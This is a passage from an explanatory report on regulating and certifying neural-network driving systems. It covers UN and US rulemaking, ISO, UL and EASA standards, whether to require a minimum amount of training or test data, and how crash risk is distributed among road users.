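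For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it asked the public to comment on the guidance's topics, and it will accept comments for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a presentation by the agency. Its fifteen possible chapters include ones on safety cases, safety management, behavioral competencies, testing methods and driving through work zones, where Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed. NHTSA plans to release the draft chapters one at a time and combine them later.

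In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. The bill also aims to replace the present mixture of state rules with a clearer federal framework. Companies would benefit from having one set of rules, but the effect on public safety would depend on what replaces the state rules, because states currently do some of the work that a federal approval authority would do in Europe. For instance, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November.

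### The same network with a supervising driver

A system that needs constant human supervision comes under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems and took effect in September 2024. It doesn't have to meet Regulation No. 185. The driver remains responsible, and the system has to pass physical tests, but the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the software could drive safely alone.

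In 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected. The approval covers the network and an attentive driver together, so it is not a finding that the network can drive without a person.

It is reasonable to require less of software that a person supervises if that person catches its mistakes. This is hard to establish until many people have used the system for a long time. A driver may watch closely during the first week but much less closely after a year without a problem, so supervision may become less reliable as the network improves. The two UN regulations also set very different requirements for systems that may run nearly the same software. A manufacturer that removes the supervising driver has to produce a full safety case, even if the network has already driven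 billions of miles under the lighter rules.

Systems that drive alone but sometimes ask a person to take over fall on the stricter side of this line. In October 2026, the Netherlands and the ETSC, together with Canada, Finland and Norway, proposed tighter rules for that handover. The system would keep the car under safe control until the handover was complete and gradually reduce its own steering and braking. If the person wasn't ready in time, it would cancel the handover and bring the car to a safer state, for example by stopping on the shoulder. It would also switch off any entertainment that the car offers only during automated driving, but not a separate mobile device like the one on which Uber's operator was watching a video.

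### Proposals on neural networks from Japan and the Netherlands

The UN rules are meant to apply to any technology, and Sidley notes that the draft doesn't require or favour a particular kind of software. The forum has dealt with artificial intelligence mainly in a separate document, which began as a draft resolution. In 2024, the drafters changed its title to "guidance document" because they didn't consider the text mature enough for a resolution, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum later adopted it under the title "Considerations on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Road Vehicles", as UNECE's *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records.

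Two proposals from October 2026 would go further. Japan wants the forum to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Japan acknowledges that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to introduce because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the main problems first, then discuss possible requirements, and only then change the text.

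Of these concerns, reproducibility is probably the easiest to address. Investigators can reproduce a decision if the manufacturer has saved the sensor data, the exact software version and any random numbers it used. A rule could require manufacturers to keep these after a crash. Finding the root cause is harder, because even a perfect replay only lets investigators test their guesses. Regulators could still ask for such tests before approval. For example, a test could remove a pedestrian from a recorded scene and check that the planned path changes more than it does when only the lighting changes. All six policies that Yang and colleagues tested would have failed this test on average.

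Requirements that apply only to end-to-end systems could conflict with the forum's own principles. Under the mandate for the next phase of its work, new proposals must be based on performance and neutral between technologies. Neutrality also has a practical benefit, because many systems combine modules with end-to-end training, and a manufacturer could argue about which category its system belongs to. The forum could avoid the conflict by requiring the same evidence from every manufacturer, such as evidence that its car responds to the pedestrian, whatever software the car uses.

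The Dutch proposal focuses more on the manufacturer than on the car. Each manufacturer would run an AI management system, a set of procedures for collecting and handling data, developing and testing its networks, controlling changes and monitoring the results. Auditors would check these procedures, much as they check the safety management system. The proposal draws on voluntary industry standards and avoids special tests for AI products.

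This would bring training under much closer supervision than the present rules do. An auditor could check whether engineers had kept the held-out data separate from the training set, or had looked for misleading cues after a failure. The auditor would still have no set number of examples to compare the training set with. How much the auditor could check would also depend on access to the data, especially if the carmaker bought the network from a supplier. In the same month, Britain presented a paper on approving automated driving systems as separate units, which would let an authority assess a supplier's system once instead of again for every vehicle. The paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

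The most debatable part of the Dutch proposal is that manufacturers wouldn't need a new approval each time they update a network. Requiring one could delay urgent repairs and leave cars with a known fault on the road for months, which would be hard to defend in a safety rule. But an update can also introduce a fault or fail to remove the old one. A reasonable compromise would be to let manufacturers release urgent repairs immediately but require them to send the authority their test results, including a comparison with the previous version on the same scenes. Authorities could reserve a full new assessment for larger changes. They would need to agree on what counts as large, because altering a few parameters can change a network's behaviour considerably, and a complete retraining may leave most of it the same.

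The forum plans to work on both end-to-end systems and thresholds for updates in its next phase. The group responsible scheduled its first meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague. It expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Governments would still have to vote on the final drafts, so manufacturers will probably develop several more generations of driving networks before any such requirements become binding.

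## What do technical standards ask for, and should there be a required number?

No binding rules on training exist yet, so developers rely mainly on voluntary technical standards, which industry experts write through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). None of the four standards that matter most for driving networks sets a minimum number of training examples, but some require developers to explain why they think they have enough.

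### From broken parts to unsuitable data

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers random hardware failures and systematic faults such as programming errors (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). Engineers list the ways each component can fail and add protection according to how dangerous each failure would be. This works well for a brake sensor, which might lose power or keep sending the same reading. Ghalan and colleagues point out that end-to-end networks fit the standard badly, because the failures of the networks that drive best are the hardest to list. A network can steer towards a pedestrian even when the computer does every multiplication correctly. Engineers still need ISO 26262 for the computer itself, but it doesn't help them decide how much training data is enough.

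ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a camera facing a low sun. The developer looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, and sets a validation target. The target may be a number of miles or tests, and the developer has to justify it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the two standards together are not enough for cars that drive without constant supervision.

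ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. (A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard.) According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it shifts the focus from the program to the data and the tools used in training. The developer uses the car's intended functions and its operational design domain (ODD) to list what the data set must contain, then checks the data against this list. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), weaknesses found on the road should also inform the requirements, so the list can grow after the car is on sale.

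UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole autonomous product and requires a safety case. Its third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The developer has to consider the effects of incomplete or biased training data and of inaccurate simulations, according to the scope text on GlobalSpec, a website that sells standards. The standard also contains long lists of prompts to remind developers of things they might overlook. One note in the scope text gives the example of injured people at the exits of a building, all calling robotaxis to take them to hospital. If a company's cars can't operate in such disorder, the company has to state this in its safety case.

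### What a justification looks like for pedestrians

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives sample requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. One requires at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and validation. Another allows labelled examples of pedestrians with up to 70% of the person hidden. Reviewers have to trace each requirement back to something the car must do, and check that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive.

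A program can check these requirements easily, but meeting them proves little. Ten thousand labelled pictures of an empty road would meet the first requirement. The limit on hidden pedestrians may make the labels more reliable, but a child who steps out from behind a van is more than 70% hidden at first. Abbaspour and colleagues give 10,000 only as an illustration and don't show how they arrived at it. A real justification would have to show how the number was calculated.

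Suppose that the developer wants to claim that her detector misses fewer than 2% of pedestrians. She shouldn't rely on an average over all pedestrians, because detectors can miss some groups more often than others. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), published by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, describes a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors. The share of children that the detectors missed was 20% higher than the share of adults. So she divides pedestrians into 16 groups, according to whether they are adults or children, by day or by night, in dry weather or in rain, and fully visible or partly hidden. The claim has to hold for each group.

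By the rule of three, testing 150 pedestrians in a group with no misses would support the claim with 95% confidence. But a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians would pass this test only 22% of the time. If she tests 1,000 in each group and allows up to 12 misses, that detector passes about 80% of the time, and one that misses 2% passes less than 5% of the time. She therefore needs 16,000 test examples in total, and each has to show a different person rather than another frame of the same one.

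The test examples must also be independent of the training set. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on two public road-mapping data sets in which the same places appeared in both the training and test data. When the researchers split the data so that no place appeared in both, the networks' measured performance fell considerably.

A reviewer can now dispute every step, for instance by asking why 2% is acceptable or why fog isn't one of the conditions. The calculation doesn't show how many training images the developer needs. She finds that out by training the network, testing it, and adding examples for any group on which it fails.

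### Aviation's "learning assurance"

Aviation has long had stricter software rules than the car industry. In 2016, Matthieu Roy, a French researcher who had worked in both industries, told IEEE Spectrum that nobody would put a machine-learning algorithm into a plane, because "you cannot prove the system is correct". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since drafted guidance on how to use machine learning in aircraft.

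The guidance calls for "learning assurance", checks on the data and the training as well as on the finished network. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project, compares methods for judging whether a data set is complete, representative and large enough. In a 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA adds that the evidence has to show that the system works reliably within its declared operational domain, which is much like a car's ODD. The applicant has to justify the amount of data, as with the standards for cars.

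EASA's AI rules for aviation are not yet final. The agency published its first formal proposal in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. By 10 September, it had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal, on how the rules apply to particular areas of aviation, was yet to come. EASA says the first proposal responds to the EU AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems. EASA is therefore already drafting, for aviation, the kind of detailed rules that the Act's effect on cars will depend on.

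SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing an industry standard. In August 2025 they said they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE has also listed a target date of 31 December 2026.

The part of EASA's aviation guidance that corresponds to driverless cars is the least settled. Earlier versions covered only systems that assist people or work with them. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new version, with comments due by 12 August. It adds training by reward and "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present. Carmakers can borrow the method, but aviation doesn't yet have an example of a network approved to operate alone under these rules.

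### The case for a required number

Critics of this approach want the standards to specify an amount. Developers would then know in advance what they had to achieve, and regulators could compare companies without judging a different argument from each. A company short of money couldn't decide a week before launch that it already had enough data. Koopman told IEEE Spectrum that deadlines and cost targets can lead companies to cut corners on safety, and cited the 1986 Challenger disaster as an example of ignoring a known risk.

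The standards don't fully resolve this worry, because developers choose the targets they have to meet. Even a developer who follows all of UL 4600 may have an inadequate safety case, since its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", according to the scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*.

The main objection to a required number is that examples differ in value, so a company can reach it with easy ones. For example, one data set might have 1 million pictures of pedestrians, 30% of them in rain, fog or snow, while another has 10 million, all in fair weather.

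| | Small, mixed weather | Large, fair weather only |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of pedestrians | 1 million | 10 million |
| Pedestrians missed in fair weather | 1% | 0.6% |
| Pedestrians missed in bad weather | 2% | 10% |
| Missed overall in a wet city (10% of encounters in bad weather) | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Missed overall in a dry city (2% of encounters in bad weather) | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The miss rates are invented, but the gain in fair weather is realistic. The large set has about 14 times as many fair-weather pictures, and on Zheng and colleagues' curve that increase would reduce the error by about 40% (though their curve measures errors in the planned path rather than miss rates). The 10% for bad weather is a guess. ITF similarly warns that networks trained in the dry climate of the western United States may need further validation before they drive in snow or heavy rain.

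If a law required 5 million pictures, the large set would pass and the small one would fail, even though the small one produces the safer detector in the wet city. Supporters of a required number could reply that the law should set a minimum for each kind of weather. A minimum of 200,000 pictures in bad weather would reverse the result. That is an improvement, but a company could still meet it with 200,000 frames of drizzle on one street. The regulator could add separate minimums for heavy rain, fog, snow, children and people with umbrellas, but developers would then collect pictures to satisfy the list.

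ITF makes the same argument about tests. If the authority announces specific scenarios, manufacturers may optimise their cars for those and leave them much less safe in other situations.

Opponents of a required number also face a problem, because a rule that required only representative data could accept a set that is too small. Suppose the developer of the small set keeps only 1,000 of her pictures, chosen at random. About 30% still show bad weather, so the set is roughly as representative as before and would pass. But 300 pictures are far too few to teach a network how pedestrians look in rain, fog and snow.

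Testing the detectors on enough new pictures from each kind of weather would show that both the fair-weather training set and the set of 1,000 were inadequate. A required number therefore makes more sense for testing than for training. The number of test pictures needed can be calculated from the miss rate and the certainty required, but the number of training pictures needed depends on the network, as Nvidia found. A legal minimum for training would soon be out of date and might force companies to collect data they didn't need.

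### Reviews, random tests, risk targets and trial periods

Several proposals try to keep companies honest without fixing the amount of training data. Koopman proposes an independent review of the safety case. Companies often object that this would reveal their secrets, but he points out that in aviation, engineering representatives work inside the companies and sign non-disclosure agreements. A reviewer would probably notice within minutes that a large data set contained no rain, but without enough skill and time she might miss that all the rain in another set came from one street. ITF warns that most people with these skills work in the private sector, and suggests that authorities could charge certification fees to pay for their own experts.

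Drawing test scenarios at random from a large pool makes it harder to train a car just to pass the test. One such pool, a British database called Safety Pool, holds 250,000 scenarios, according to ITF, and companies earn access by contributing new ones. Suppose a car passes all 100 scenarios on a published list but would fail 5% of other scenarios. If the authority instead draws 100 scenarios at random, the car has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all. But a car that fails only one scenario in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing the same test, so random tests are poor at finding rare faults. They also can't include a tipping truck unless someone has added one to the pool.

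A regulator could also set a limit on risk and let the company choose its evidence, as the EU does with its indicative figure for deaths per hour. This rewards the company for making cars safe rather than for collecting data. The company then has to work out how reliable the network must be to meet the limit. Suppose that the limit is one pedestrian death per billion miles, that the car has to brake or swerve for a pedestrian once every 10,000 miles, and that one collision in ten is fatal. In a billion miles, the car has 100,000 such encounters and may hit ten people, so it can fail once in 10,000 encounters. If one collision in five is fatal, it can fail only once in 20,000. The detector can miss a pedestrian in single frames much more often than this, provided it detects her in the next frame and the car still stops in time.

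ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the developer has already converted the limit into error rates in this way. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* says nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Governments would also have to agree on the limit. Koopman and Widen cite research finding that people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance might require a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is five to six times lower than its human benchmark, so Waymo would meet only the lower standard.

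The last proposal is staged release. ITF suggests something like a learner's permit, under which a car drives in a limited area with a human supervisor until the authority has enough confidence in it. The company would report crashes, times the system switched itself off and perhaps near misses, along with the distance driven and the conditions. The developer with the fair-weather data could start in dry weather, collect recordings of rain with a supervisor on board, and extend the service once the detector had passed a separate test in rain.

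ITF's report, which grew out of a January 2023 meeting, argues that driverless fleets have covered too few miles for a fair comparison with human drivers. That was reasonable when each company had driven one to three million miles, and it is still true for deaths, but it is no longer true for injury crashes. Staged release can therefore provide useful evidence, but while the company collects it, other road users share the risk without having been asked.

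### Who bears the remaining risk

Any of these proposals could result in a single figure for deaths or crashes, and a fleet with a better figure than human drivers would seem safe enough. The argument for accepting this standard is strong, because people die unnecessarily every year that regulators keep a safer car off the road. Some researchers would therefore allow automated cars as soon as they are 10% safer than human drivers.

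Koopman and Widen agree that lower total harm is necessary but argue that it is not sufficient, because the total doesn't show who is harmed or why. They quote another researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They also imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs. A court could find a human driver negligent for that, and they see no reason to excuse a computer. Early release can also put present road users in more danger so that later versions will be safer for future ones.

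The two data sets raise the same problem. In the dry city, the detector trained on the large set has a lower overall miss rate, 0.8% against 1.0%, so a regulator who considered only that rate would prefer it. But it would miss a person walking in the rain five times as often as the other detector. People who have no car or work outdoors would probably bear more than their share of this risk.

An expert group advising the European Commission proposed that automated cars should not put any category of road user at greater risk than before. Applied strictly, this rule would ban the car in the example, which saves 900 lives overall but kills 100 more pedestrians. The rule is also hard to check. Even if no group is really worse off, a regulator who compares 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears significantly worse off.

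A more workable rule would require companies to publish results for the main groups and to look for a cause when a group appears worse off. Koopman and Widen predict that at least some of the public will object to a pattern of harm that a company could reduce at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. In the dry city, the company could suspend its service when it rains until the detector improves. This would remove about 2% of its encounters with pedestrians and keep the lower miss rate in fair weather, but some passengers would then ride with human drivers on wet roads.
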